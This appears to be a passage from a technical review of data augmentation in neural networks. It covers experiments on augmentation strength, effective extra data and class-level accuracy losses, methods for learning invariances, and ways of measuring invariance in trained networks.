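In one test, the model had to predict the sum of six inputs, which every training example listed in increasing order. There are 720 orderings, few enough to compute the fully augmented objective exactly. Using 16 fixed orderings instead of four improved the result substantially, and using 64 improved it a little more. With 64, the error on randomly reordered test inputs closely followed that of full augmentation and of streaming, which drew 500 orderings over the run. Streaming also reached a low error, but its gradient kept fluctuating.

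### Full groups and limited ranges

The exact theorems do not cover most practical augmentation. Rotations of up to 15 degrees in either direction do not form a group, because two 10-degree rotations combine into a 20-degree rotation, which is outside the range. The augmented objective is then no longer symmetric in weight space, and gradient flow can leave the equivariant weights, as it does in the one-weight example when the flip probability is 0.1. Random crops and masking do not form groups either.

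Training on a smaller group gives exact results only for that group. An ensemble trained on the four 90-degree rotations is exactly equivariant to those rotations, but not necessarily to a 45-degree rotation. For continuous rotations, Gerken and Kessel show that the remaining error is at most proportional to the largest gap between any rotation and the nearest one used in training. In their clothing experiment, an ensemble trained on 16 evenly spaced rotations kept its prediction for more than 90 per cent of randomly chosen angles. The bound still requires training on rotations around the full circle, and gives no estimate for a network trained on a range of 15 degrees.

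Augmentation strength is therefore not adjustable in these theorems. They give exact results for a uniform draw over the whole group and no results for weaker augmentation, even if it would produce a nearly invariant network. In the one-weight example, the slope at the equivariant weights can change continuously with the flip probability, but how far a real network then moves has to be measured.

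Covering the whole group may also be undesirable, even when every transformation leaves the label correct. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) points out that if the orientations in a dataset are unevenly distributed, orientation can carry information about the label, which full augmentation discards. It proves that a network with hard-wired invariance loses the same information when trained by gradient descent, because its updates do not depend on how each example is oriented. For example, if most photographs of one object are upright and most of another are sideways, a model trained with only small rotations can use that difference, but a fully rotation-invariant model cannot.

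## Accuracy experiments that vary the type and strength of augmentation

The exact theorems do not cover most practical augmentation recipes, so the direct way to study these is to train networks at many settings and compare their accuracy on test images. The main experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2023. Work from 2025 examines whether a dataset has the symmetry that an augmentation assumes, which the earlier experiments left open.

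### How many photographs an augmentation is worth

A gain of one percentage point means more at 95 per cent accuracy than at 70, so raw gains are hard to compare. Geiping and colleagues convert each gain into an equivalent number of extra photographs. They used CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but several times as many images. After removing duplicates and every image that also appears in CIFAR-10, they had 193,523 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on 13 subsets of between 1,000 and 192,000 images, first without augmentation and then with various augmentations. Every run lasted 60,000 steps of 128 images, regardless of subset size.

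A power law described how accuracy grew with the number of training images $x$:

$$f(x)=a\,x^{-c}+b$$

They fitted the three constants separately for each augmentation. When $a$ is negative and $c$ positive, accuracy climbs towards a ceiling of $b$. If $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the curve without augmentation and $f_{\text{aug}}$ the curve with it, the number of effective extra samples is

$$v(x)=f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big)-x$$

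The inverse $f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}$ gives the number of images that an unaugmented network needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose, with invented constants, that accuracy without augmentation is $1-10x^{-0.4}$ for $x$ training images, which gives 86.8 per cent for 50,000 images and 91.5 per cent for 150,000. If a network trained with augmentation reaches 91.5 per cent on 50,000 images, the augmentation improves accuracy as much as adding 100,000 images to those 50,000 would.

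Geiping and colleagues report this value at 50,000 images for TrivialAug, their name for TrivialAugment combined with flips and random crops. This is the peak, and the value of TrivialAug falls quickly as real images are added. Horizontal flips are worth less on small datasets but keep their value longer, up to about 350,000 images according to the fitted curve, an extrapolation well beyond the measured range.

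Geiping and colleagues also replaced each image with a fixed number of augmented copies, made before training. The table gives the ratio of effective to actual dataset size for 48,000 real images. A value of 2 means the network did as well as one trained without augmentation on twice as many images, and a value below 1 means augmentation made the network do worse.

| Augmentation | One fixed copy | Two | Four | New copy each time |
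|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 0.99 | 1.55 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Flips and crops | 0.99 | 1.93 | 2.94 | 3.79 |
| TrivialAug with flips and crops | 0.70 | 1.31 | 1.98 | about 4 |
| Vertical flips | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Replacing every photograph with a single TrivialAug copy reduced accuracy as much as discarding 30 per cent of the data. Using two copies of each photograph more than made up for this loss, and an unlimited supply of copies quadrupled the effective size of the dataset. Extra copies did not help with blur, because a fixed blur produces the same copy of a photograph every time.

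The figure of "about 4" is at the limit of what the reference runs could measure. It corresponds to 144,000 extra images, while the headline number is 100,000, because the table interpolates between measured accuracies and the headline number comes from the fitted power laws. The true value is therefore uncertain by tens of thousands of images. Using other formulas for the curves left the broad trends unchanged but changed the value of some augmentations, such as perspective distortion. The values also depend on how long the networks train.

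The exchange rate also depends on the test set. On MNIST, random horizontal flips had a rate of 0.40, because most digits look wrong when mirrored. Blur was harmful on CINIC-10 test images but had a rate of 1.40 when the same networks classified CIFAR-10 images, which were processed slightly differently. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of deliberately corrupted images, networks trained with blur reached an accuracy that unaugmented networks never reached with any amount of clean data. Some of the benefit of augmentation therefore comes from preparing a network for unusual inputs, which a test set from the same source as the training data does not measure.

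As the extra-data account predicts, Geiping and colleagues found that wider versions of ResNet-18 gained more from augmentation and kept gaining at larger dataset sizes. At 48,000 images, TrivialAug with flips and crops had the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by 2.5 for the tiny ResNet-8 and by about 4 for ResNet-18. The pattern across architectures is less clear. They attribute the Swin Transformer's small gain to the knowledge of images built into its design. But their Swin Transformer reached only 78 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with TrivialAug, against 95 per cent for ResNet-18, so we can probably infer little from it about well-trained transformers.

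### Networks that are invariant by design

Geiping and colleagues tested the invariance account with three versions of ResNet-18 that are invariant to horizontal flips by design. The first averages the predictions for an image and its mirror image during training and testing. The second uses a fixed rule to choose one of the two as input, so an image and its mirror image always lead to the same input. The third builds the symmetry into its convolution filters.

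All three did better than an ordinary network trained without augmentation, but an ordinary network trained with random flips beat them on small and medium-sized training sets. The invariant networks caught up as the number of images increased, so their advantage over plain training grows with more data, while augmentation's advantage shrinks.

The comparison with the prediction-averaging network is the most informative. That network's objective is the error term from the kernel derivation, and training with random flips adds only the variance penalty. On small datasets the network trained with random flips predicted better, even though the prediction-averaging network also averaged its predictions at test time. This is strong evidence that invariance isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't settle whether the penalty or the randomness is responsible, since random flips also add gradient noise.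 Geiping and colleagues favour a regularising effect connected with flat solutions, based on separate measurements of gradient noise and flatness.

They also built a task whose symmetry they knew exactly. They took one photograph from each CIFAR-10 class and trained a network to tell the ten photographs apart when each could be rotated by any angle. The training and test sets contained different rotations but no flipped or shifted pictures. Training with flips and random crops still improved test accuracy. The gain from crops was very large, and crops helped even more when the network had to classify rotated CIFAR-10 images that it had never seen.

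The result conflicts with the idea that augmentation helps only by imitating the test data or enforcing its symmetries, but it doesn't show that arbitrary distortions help. A shifted photograph of a frog is still recognisably the same photograph, so crops don't change the correct answer, even though the data contain no shifted pictures. A transformation that turned one photograph into another would presumably do harm.

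### Larger models need stronger augmentation

If augmentation acts as regularisation, the best strength should depend on the sizes of the model and the dataset. Cubuk and colleagues tested both predictions in their RandAugment experiments. They trained Wide-ResNets, convolutional networks with an adjustable number of filters per layer, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each image received one random transformation from their list of 14, at a magnitude between 0 and 30, in addition to ordinary flips and shifts. They averaged 20 runs per setting.

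The best magnitude rose steadily with network width across the seven widths tested, as one would expect of a regulariser, because a more flexible network can fit more accidents of the training set. The settings later chosen for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best setting was one transformation at magnitude 2 for a narrow network and two transformations at magnitude 14 for one five times as wide. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the best magnitude was 9 for a ResNet-50 and 17 for the larger EfficientNet-B5. The larger network also received larger images, so the ImageNet difference may not be due to network size alone.

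With 1,000 to 10,000 images, a wide network gained more from augmentation when it had less data (up to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5), which is consistent with both the extra-data and regularisation accounts. But the best magnitude increased with the number of images, the opposite of the pattern in the two-feature linear model, where the best jitter shrinks as data accumulate. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that aggressive distortion leaves too little signal in a small dataset. Training time may also matter, because a network may need many steps to learn from heavily distorted pictures. If the small datasets received the same 200 passes as the full set, 1,000 images would provide only about 1,600 training steps, compared with 70,000 for 45,000 images.

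The paper's settings for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, follow the opposite trend. With the core set of 73,000 images, the best magnitude was 9 for both a narrow and a wide network. With another 531,000 easier images, it fell to 5 for the narrow network and 7 for the wide one. These experiments show that the CIFAR-10 trend does not always hold, but they do not prove that weaker augmentation works better with more data, because weight decay and training length also differed between them.

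On SVHN, RandAugment raised the narrow network's accuracy about as much as 531,000 additional images did. The network reached 96.7 per cent on the core set with standard augmentation, 98.2 per cent with the additional images, and 98.3 per cent with RandAugment on the core set alone.

Accuracy was less sensitive to how the strength varied during training. Keeping the magnitude constant, drawing it at random, and raising it gradually all gave 97.2 or 97.3 per cent on CIFAR-10. Adjusting the magnitude of rotation separately from that of the other transformations improved accuracy by only about 0.2 points. The choice of transformations mattered more: adding rotation to a random selection of other transformations raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, whereas adding posterisation, which reduces the number of colour levels, lowered it by 0.3. These results are consistent with Lin and colleagues'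 finding that a wide range of strengths can work about equally well in classification.

### Affinity and diversity

A sweep of magnitudes finds a good setting but doesn't show what distinguishes good augmentations from bad ones. In *Affinity and Diversity*, Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) proposed two measurements to explain the difference. They tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, most of them single transformations.

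Affinity measures how strange the augmented images look to a network trained without them. Take a model $m$ trained on clean images, and let $A(m,D)$ be its accuracy on a dataset $D$. The affinity of an augmentation is

$$A(m,D'_{\text{val}})-A(m,D_{\text{val}})$$

where $D_{\text{val}}$ is a set of held-out images and $D'_{\text{val}}$ is the same set after augmentation. An affinity of zero means that the network classifies augmented images as well as clean ones, and a large negative value means that it often fails on them. A shift in the data that does not affect the network's decisions has no effect on affinity.

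Diversity is the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation, based on the idea that more varied data are harder to fit. The training loss includes the variance penalty, so diversity is closely related to the quantity in the kernel derivation, but it also includes any part of the error term that the network fails to remove. Computing diversity requires a full training run, which takes as much computation as measuring test accuracy directly, so it helps explain results but doesn't save work in finding an augmentation recipe.

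Neither affinity nor diversity predicted accuracy on its own. Several of the best CIFAR-10 augmentations improved accuracy by more than 2 percentage points despite affinities below −15 points, including rotating half the images by 45 degrees and cutout with a 16-pixel square. Among augmentations with similar diversity, those with higher affinity gave higher accuracy, and greater diversity generally helped when affinity was similar.

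*DivAug* (2021) measured diversity by the variance across augmented copies instead of by the training loss. Accuracy gains generally rose with diversity on this measure too, while affinity tended to fall. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that later studies also found the largest gains where affinity and diversity were both high.

In one experiment in *Affinity and Diversity*, the researchers rotated CIFAR-10 images by 60 degrees in a random direction, varying only the probability of rotation, from 10 to 90 per cent. Affinity fell linearly as the probability increased, because it equals the probability times the change in accuracy on a rotated image. Test accuracy rose and then fell.

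All three accounts of augmentation can explain that peak. If augmentation acts as extra data, too few rotated copies add little, and too many leave the network short of the upright images it will meet in the test. If rotation teaches a useful invariance, the network needs both versions of each image to learn it. If augmentation is a penalty, the variance it creates is largest at intermediate probabilities, and the best compromise between bias and variance lies between no rotation and constant rotation. Changing the probability alters the average image, the variance penalty and the gradient noise together, so accuracy alone can't separate their effects. The same problem affects the curves for magnitude and dataset size. Experiments that remove one mechanism while keeping the others, such as the comparison with flip-invariant networks, distinguish the accounts better.

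Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues ran two experiments of this more selective kind. In one, they augmented every training image once and kept the result fixed, so the number of distinct images stayed the same. Almost every augmentation gave lower accuracy than clean training, and the few exceptions were within the margin of error. They conclude that augmentation has to increase the number of distinct examples to help. Geiping and colleagues also found that accuracy fell with one fixed copy.

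In the other experiment, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues switched augmentation off partway through training. Turning every image upside down throughout training lowered accuracy by almost 50 per cent compared with clean training, but doing so for only the first third raised final accuracy above the clean baseline. Networks trained only on mirrored images early on, and on the originals later, did better than networks trained with flips at probability one half throughout. The benefit therefore depends on the timing as well as the transformation. Neither the augmented objective nor its best solution can explain the effect of timing, because both assume a fixed strength. They also note that switching off weight decay, or lowering a large learning rate, at the right moment can work in a similar way.

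### Classes that lose accuracy

The experiments so far report average accuracy, which can hide large drops in individual classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) showed that the augmentation strength or weight decay with the best average accuracy can leave some classes much worse off than milder settings do, by as much as 20 percentage points on ImageNet. The harm can carry over to other tasks. When they pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and used it on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, adding random crops to the pretraining cut accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70 to 30 per cent.

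In *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet using random crops enlarged to full size. Each crop covers a random fraction of the image's area, between a lower limit $s$ and 100 per cent, so a smaller $s$ means stronger augmentation. The usual setting is $s=8$ per cent. For each class, they measured how far accuracy at this setting fell below the class's best accuracy at any strength.

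Many of the apparent losses in accuracy came from the labels. ImageNet gives each image one label, but some images show several objects and some classes are nearly synonyms, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". With improved annotations that allow several correct labels per image, the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. For the 50 classes that seemed worst affected, the average loss shrank from 5 points to 1. Accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63 to 47 per cent under the original labels as the crops grew stronger, but under the improved labels it was highest with the strongest crops.

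Even the remaining drops may be slightly too large, because the measure compares the best of several settings with a fixed one, and chance variation tends to increase that difference. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a 4-point drop in a class's accuracy amounts to two images.

The researchers sorted the confusions behind the accuracy losses into four types. About 53 per cent were between closely related classes, such as "frying pan" and "wok". Another 21 per cent were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, and 16 per cent were between classes that are practically the same. The remaining 10 per cent were between unrelated classes, such as "bath towel" and "pillow".

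Strong crops cause such mistakes by breaking the assumption that a transformation preserves the label. A small window cut from a photograph of a car may contain only a wheel but still be labelled "car". The network learns to call wheels cars, and accuracy on the "wheel" class falls, although augmenting the wheel images is not the cause. This explains why switching off augmentation for the classes that lost accuracy did not remove the losses in the 2022 paper. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the crops for the classes that had gained the most wrong predictions, such as "car". The table compares the policies.

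| Crop policy | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s=8\%$ for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| $s=60\%$ for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No augmentation for classes that lose accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Weaker crops for 50 classes that attract false predictions | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Changing the augmentation strength for one class in twenty recovered 2.4 points of accuracy on the affected classes and barely lowered the average. Removing augmentation from the affected classes lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points. The same approach worked for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, where weakening the crops for only ten classes raised accuracy on its affected classes from 52.3 to 55.5 per cent. The problem is therefore not limited to convolutional networks.

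The best augmentation strength differs between classes, so using one strength for all of them is a compromise. A strength that reduces variance for most classes adds bias for those whose crops resemble something else. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extended this line of work to methods that blend images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) tested, on five datasets, a method for reducing the extra gap that augmentation creates between the best and worst classes.

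### Learning the strength from the training data

Searching for a good strength by trial and error requires many training runs and a set of held-out images. It would be simpler to treat the strength as another adjustable number and let training choose it. The training loss alone cannot do this. In the two-feature linear model, suppose that least squares gives the jittered feature a weight of 0.5. Jitter of variance $t$ then raises the lowest achievable training loss by

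$$\frac{0.25\,t}{1+t}$$

which is 0 at $t=0$, 0.125 at $t=1$ and 0.2 at $t=4$. The expected error on new data was lowest at $t=1$, but training loss is lowest at zero. The same happens whenever jitter leaves the average input unchanged, because the variance penalty can only add to the loss.

For a flexible network the situation is slightly better. It can fit every copy of a 6 turned by up to, say, 40 degrees, so over that range the loss is nearly flat. It rises steeply once rotated sixes start to look like nines. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, took advantage of this shape. Their method, Augerino, describes the augmentation by a list of ranges $\theta$, one each for rotation, shear, and shifts and scalings in two directions. It minimises

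$$\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mu_\theta}\big[\ell(f_w(gx))\big]+\lambda R(\theta),\qquad R(\theta)=-\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

over the weights and the ranges together. Here $\mu_\theta$ is the distribution of transformations with those ranges, and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. The added term rewards wider ranges. Where the loss is flat, even a weak reward widens the range, and where the loss rises steeply, the range stops growing. To calculate how the loss changes with a range, the program writes a random angle as $\theta\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The loss is then an ordinary function of $\theta$ for each draw of $\epsilon$.

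Augerino learned different degrees of invariance in three tests. On handwritten digits at random orientations, it learned a range covering all rotations and reached 98.9 per cent accuracy. In the second test, the network had to identify one of two video-game characters and tell whether it was upright or upside down. Every picture was within 45 degrees of one of these positions, and Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees either way, the largest that never changes the answer. When the task was to predict the angle of a rotated face, the range shrank to about 0.003 radians, or a sixth of a degree.

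On CIFAR-10, Augerino reached 93.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.6 for a standard recipe of flips and crops and 90.6 without augmentation. That result used four transformed copies of each image and averaged the network's predictions over them. With one copy, Augerino reached 92.2 per cent, slightly below the standard recipe, so part of the gain came from averaging.

Augerino works only when the loss has a particular shape. In the linear example, the square of a jitter's range is proportional to its variance, so the added term amounts to subtracting a multiple of $t$, say $0.05t$. The combined objective rises from $t=0$ to $t\approx1.24$ and falls indefinitely after that. Training would shrink the jitter to zero if it started below $t\approx1.24$ and increase it without limit if it started above, so it would never settle at $t=1$, the strength with the lowest expected error. Augerino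 finds the widest augmentation that still lets the model fit the training data, which is a sensible target if the main danger is changing the label but a poor one if the aim is to balance bias against variance.

The marginal likelihood offers a criterion that needs no added reward. Van der Wilk and colleagues (2018) used it to learn invariances in Gaussian processes, the Bayesian counterpart of kernel models. It is the probability that the model gives to the training labels $y$ on average over all its possible weights, before it has fitted any of them:

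$$p(y\mid X,\theta)=\int p(y\mid X,w,\theta)\,p(w)\,dw$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior over weights. The marginal likelihood is higher for an invariant model only when the labels support the invariance. A model that can fit anything spreads its probability over many possible labellings and gives little to each one. For example, four photographs that form two mirror-image pairs have 16 possible labellings if each photograph can take one of two labels. A model that labels each photograph independently gives each labelling a probability of 1/16. A flip-invariant model can produce only the four labellings in which mirror images agree, and gives each of them 1/4. If the labels agree within each pair, both models can fit them perfectly, but the invariant model's marginal likelihood is four times as high. If the labels differ within either pair, the invariant model's marginal likelihood is zero.

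The marginal likelihood integral is usually impossible to compute for deep networks, so Benton and colleagues chose a simpler term. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) returns to the marginal likelihood but maximises a computable lower bound on it.

### Testing whether a dataset has the assumed symmetry

Learning the augmentation strength shows how far a transformation can go before the labels change. Whether the transformed inputs occur in the data is a separate question. An upside-down coffee mug is still a mug, for example, but photographs usually show mugs upright. *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, published in October 2025, provides a test for this kind of asymmetry.

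To run the test, the researchers leave half the dataset alone, apply a random transformation from the group to each example in the other half, and train a small network to tell the two halves apart. They then measure its accuracy on new examples. If every orientation is equally likely, the halves look the same and accuracy stays near 50 per cent. If all the examples share one orientation, accuracy approaches 100 per cent when the group of transformations is large. Bouyahia and colleagues used a classifier in the same way to estimate how far augmentation had shifted their data.

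For a finite group, the best possible accuracy has a simple formula. If the $r$ versions of an input occur with probabilities $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_r$, it is

$$1-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{r}\min\!\Big(\frac1r,\,\theta_i\Big)$$

With four 90-degree rotations, the result is 0.5 if all orientations are equally common. If 70 per cent of the examples are upright and the other three orientations have 10 per cent each, the result is 0.725. If all are upright, it is 0.875. It cannot reach 1 because a quarter of the randomly rotated examples end up upright by chance.

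Several standard scientific datasets are far from symmetric under three-dimensional rotation, including the molecular collections QM9 and MD17, the materials dataset OC20 and the 3D shapes of ModelNet40. The convention used to record a structure can fix its orientation even when orientation has no physical meaning.

Augmentation may still suit an asymmetric dataset, because the orientations may be unrelated to the labels. The paper therefore also compares the test loss for predicting labels from orientation alone, with and without random rotation. If random rotation makes this loss much larger, augmentation is likely to do harm.

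The paper also analyses ridge regression with an invariant true function. Augmentation can hurt if a feature that changes under the transformations is strongly correlated with one that doesn't, because it stops the model from using the changing feature, which would have helped prediction. When there are fewer features than examples and almost no ridge penalty, augmentation always helps, even if the data are asymmetric. It can hurt when there are more features than examples, even if the data are perfectly symmetric, as Lin and colleagues also found.

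The second measurement is necessary because rotating molecules can improve accuracy even when the classifier test finds strongly preferred orientations, as it does in QM9. When Benton and colleagues trained a network without built-in symmetry to predict one of the energy levels in QM9, random rotations and shifts cut its average error from 52.7 to 36.5 thousandths of an electronvolt. Augerino, which learned the ranges of rotation and shift itself, reached 38.3.

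## Measurements of invariance in trained networks

Random rotations lowered the error on QM9, but the lower error does not establish whether the network became invariant to rotation. To test for invariance, researchers transform a trained network's inputs and record how much its outputs or internal activations change. If the invariance account is right, these should hardly change. On the regularisation account, augmentation reduces the output variance only until reducing it further would worsen the fit too much. Several published measurements appear to contradict one another, largely because the researchers measured different things.

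### How to measure invariance

The most direct method compares a network's output for an image with its output for a transformed copy. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) measured how often the network's top class changed and how much the probability of the original top class changed on average. They needed both measures because the top class can change when two classes are nearly tied, even if the probabilities change very little.

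Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, also compared logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities. For an image $x$ and a transformation $g$, their measure is

$$\tfrac12\lVert f(x)-f(gx)\rVert^2$$

Suppose a two-class network gives an upright digit the logits $(6,0)$ and a rotated copy $(12,0)$. The probability of the first class is above 0.997 for both images, but the logit measure is 18. If the test images come in random orientations, the average of this measure equals the variance of the logits over each orbit, which is the variance penalty for squared loss evaluated on test images.

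Activations inside a network have no natural scale, so raw differences between them mean little. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, divide by a baseline. If $d$ is the mean squared difference between two images' activations in a layer, and $N$ the number of test images, the invariance score of image $x_i$ is

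$$\sigma_i=1-\frac{d(x_i,\,gx_i)}{\frac1N\sum_{j}d(x_i,\,x_j)}$$

One invariance score compares a network's activations for an image and a transformed copy. It is 1 if the activations are identical, and 0 if they differ as much as those for two different images typically do. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach to one unit at a time, dividing its variance across transformations by its variance across images, so a ratio of 0 means exact invariance. If a unit outputs 4 and 6 for two rotations of one photograph, and 9 and 11 for the same rotations of another, its variance is 2 across rotations and 12.5 across photographs, and the ratio is 0.16.

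Which network measures as more invariant can depend on whether the measure includes a baseline. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary convolutional networks, trained on randomly rotated digits, with networks designed to respect 45-degree rotations. The specially designed networks were more invariant when measured by the angle between feature vectors for copies of the same image, but the ordinary networks were more invariant when that angle was taken relative to the typical angle between different images. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the ordinary networks may spread different images further apart, which improves their relative score even if the copies of each image move more.

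Feature maps cause another difficulty. Each map in a convolutional layer is a grid that records where in the picture a pattern occurs. If the picture shifts, the map of an equivariant layer shifts with it, and a comparison unit by unit counts this orderly movement as a failure of invariance. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, try to separate the two properties by comparing subspaces, meaning the main patterns of variation in a layer's activations. They arrange the activations in a matrix with one row for each grid position and one column for each combination of image and channel. A second matrix holds the activations for the transformed images. For each matrix they keep enough patterns to explain 99 per cent of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis then finds pairs of weighted combinations, one from each matrix, that correlate as strongly as possible. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation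 of pair $i$, and $w_i$ and $v_i$ are its two sets of weights, the scores for $r$ pairs are

$$S_{\text{equiv}}=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^r\rho_i,\qquad S_{\text{inv}}=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^r\rho_i\,\big|\cos(w_i,v_i)\big|$$

A high equivariance score with a low invariance score is supposed to mean that the layer keeps the information but stores it differently after the transformation.

### Shifting a picture by one pixel

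ImageNet networks usually train on random crops, so an image and the same image shifted by one pixel are equally likely to appear in training. Azulay and Weiss tested whether this makes the networks invariant to such shifts. They shifted 1,000 ImageNet validation images by one pixel each, a change that people cannot see. When they prepared the images with the cropping procedure used in training, the top class changed for 6 to 7 per cent of images in three widely used networks. When they shrank each image and placed it on a black background before shifting it, the top class changed for 18 to 20 per cent. For some networks and procedures, it changed for close to 30 per cent.

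The architecture is part of the cause. Many layers save computation by applying their filters only at every second position. A filter that responds only when an ear is in the centre of its field may detect the ear at even positions and miss it at odd ones. In InceptionResNetV2 the combined spacing across layers is 60 pixels, so the architecture guarantees exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

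The augmented objective contains only copies of training images, so although augmentation could in principle teach the network to compensate, it does not directly reward invariance on unfamiliar images. To test this, Azulay and Weiss scored how typical each test image was by comparing its features with those of its ten most similar training images. They cropped all the images by the procedure used in training. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the top class for the most typical images, but changed it nearly 30 per cent of the time for the least typical. ImageNet photographs are quite uniform (most of the Tibetan terriers appear in centred close-ups of the face), so a network can fit the training set while being invariant only for similarly composed pictures. Networks are also more confident about typical images, which makes their top class harder to change. Azulay and Weiss found that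 confidence also predicted sensitivity, but apparently less well than typicality did.

They then varied the augmentation used to train ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. One network was trained without augmentation, one on shrunken pictures placed at random on a black background, and one on enlarged and cropped pictures. Augmentation made the networks more invariant to shifts mainly for test images prepared in the same way as the training images. By contrast, a small network that evaluated its filters at every position was invariant to shifts even for picture sizes it had never seen. Its accuracy was roughly 80 per cent, about the same as that of the same kind of network with skipped positions.

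### Stable outputs from changing features

Hernández-García and colleagues studied a network with nine convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10 with strong augmentation, including geometric distortions and changes of contrast and brightness. They computed the invariance score of every layer for 10,000 test images, with five random transformations. No layer scored higher than the raw pixels, which means that augmented training had not brought the copies of an image closer together, relative to the distance between different images, than they were at the input.

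They then added a term to the objective that penalises the distance between copies of the same image in each layer, relative to the distance between all images in the batch. With this term, invariance increased with depth in every layer except the last, where they think the classification task dominates. Accuracy was 92.2 per cent with the term and 91.5 per cent without it. This small difference may not come from invariance, because the term requires several copies of each image in a batch, which also changes the gradient noise.

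Moskalev and colleagues found the same contrast between outputs and internal workings. They trained fully connected networks on 10,000 MNIST digits, excluding 9s, transformed by either 90-degree rotations or sideways shifts. One group of networks had the invariance built in, another trained with augmentation alone, and a third trained with augmentation and the logit measure as a penalty. Besides accuracy and logit change, they measured saliency similarity, which compares the pixels that most influence the prediction before and after a transformation. A similarity of 1 means the network relies on the same parts of the digit in every orientation.

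| Network | Accuracy, rotations | Logit change | Saliency similarity | Accuracy, shifts | Logit change | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 | 96.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The augmented networks were almost as accurate as the invariant ones. When a digit was rotated, their output probabilities changed only moderately, but their logits varied widely, and they used different parts of the digit for each orientation. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that augmented networks learn a separate set of features for every orientation.

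Augmentation probably leaves so much variation in the logits because the variance penalty under the logistic loss nearly vanishes once the network is confident on every copy. For example, a network that gives a digit the logits $(6,0)$ in one orientation and $(12,0)$ in another incurs almost no extra loss, whereas squared loss would penalise the difference in full.

A network's outputs can also be stable when its features are not, as in the $|u|$ network, whose hidden units swap while its output stays the same. Sevetlidis (2026) proves a general version of this in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*. If we add to any network a feature that records the input's orientation, and the last layer ignores it, the predictions stay exactly the same but the features are no longer invariant. Testing the outputs can therefore settle whether the features are invariant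 only if we make extra assumptions, such as that the last layer always maps different feature vectors to different outputs. A typical classifier violates this assumption because it compresses hundreds of features into a handful of class scores.

Measurements of features and of outputs can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Kvinge and colleagues found that when ordinary networks were trained on rotated digits, invariance increased during training in the final feature vector and the output probabilities. The equivariance of individual layers did not, apart from a small jump at the start. Their test could detect only feature maps that rotate in the same way as the image, so it would miss equivariance in a network that also rearranges its channels, as the $|u|$ network does.

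### Stronger augmentation and small networks

Most of these studies compare training with and without augmentation, but Quiroga and colleagues varied its strength. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with progressively wider sets of rotations, scalings or shifts, and always measured invariance over the widest set. Networks trained with wider sets had a smaller ratio of variance across transformations to variance across images, meaning they were more invariant. Most of the change was in the fully connected layers at the end of the network, with occasional smaller changes in the last convolutional layers.

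This does not necessarily conflict with the result of Hernández-García and colleagues. Their network had no fully connected layers, where Quiroga and colleagues saw most of the change. They also compared a network trained with augmentation to raw pixels, not to a network trained without it, so augmentation may have improved the scores without raising them above the pixel level.

The choice of measure affected even the direction of the result. Quiroga and colleagues repeated the sweep with an older measure by Goodfellow and co-authors, which counts how often a unit's output exceeds a high threshold. This measure did not show the trend and often rated augmented networks as less invariant. Quiroga and colleagues treat that as a defect, because they assume that augmentation makes networks more invariant and judge each measure by whether it detects this. Their sweep is therefore not fully independent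 evidence for the assumption. They also cite the accuracy that unaugmented networks lose on transformed images, and this evidence does not depend on the invariance measures.

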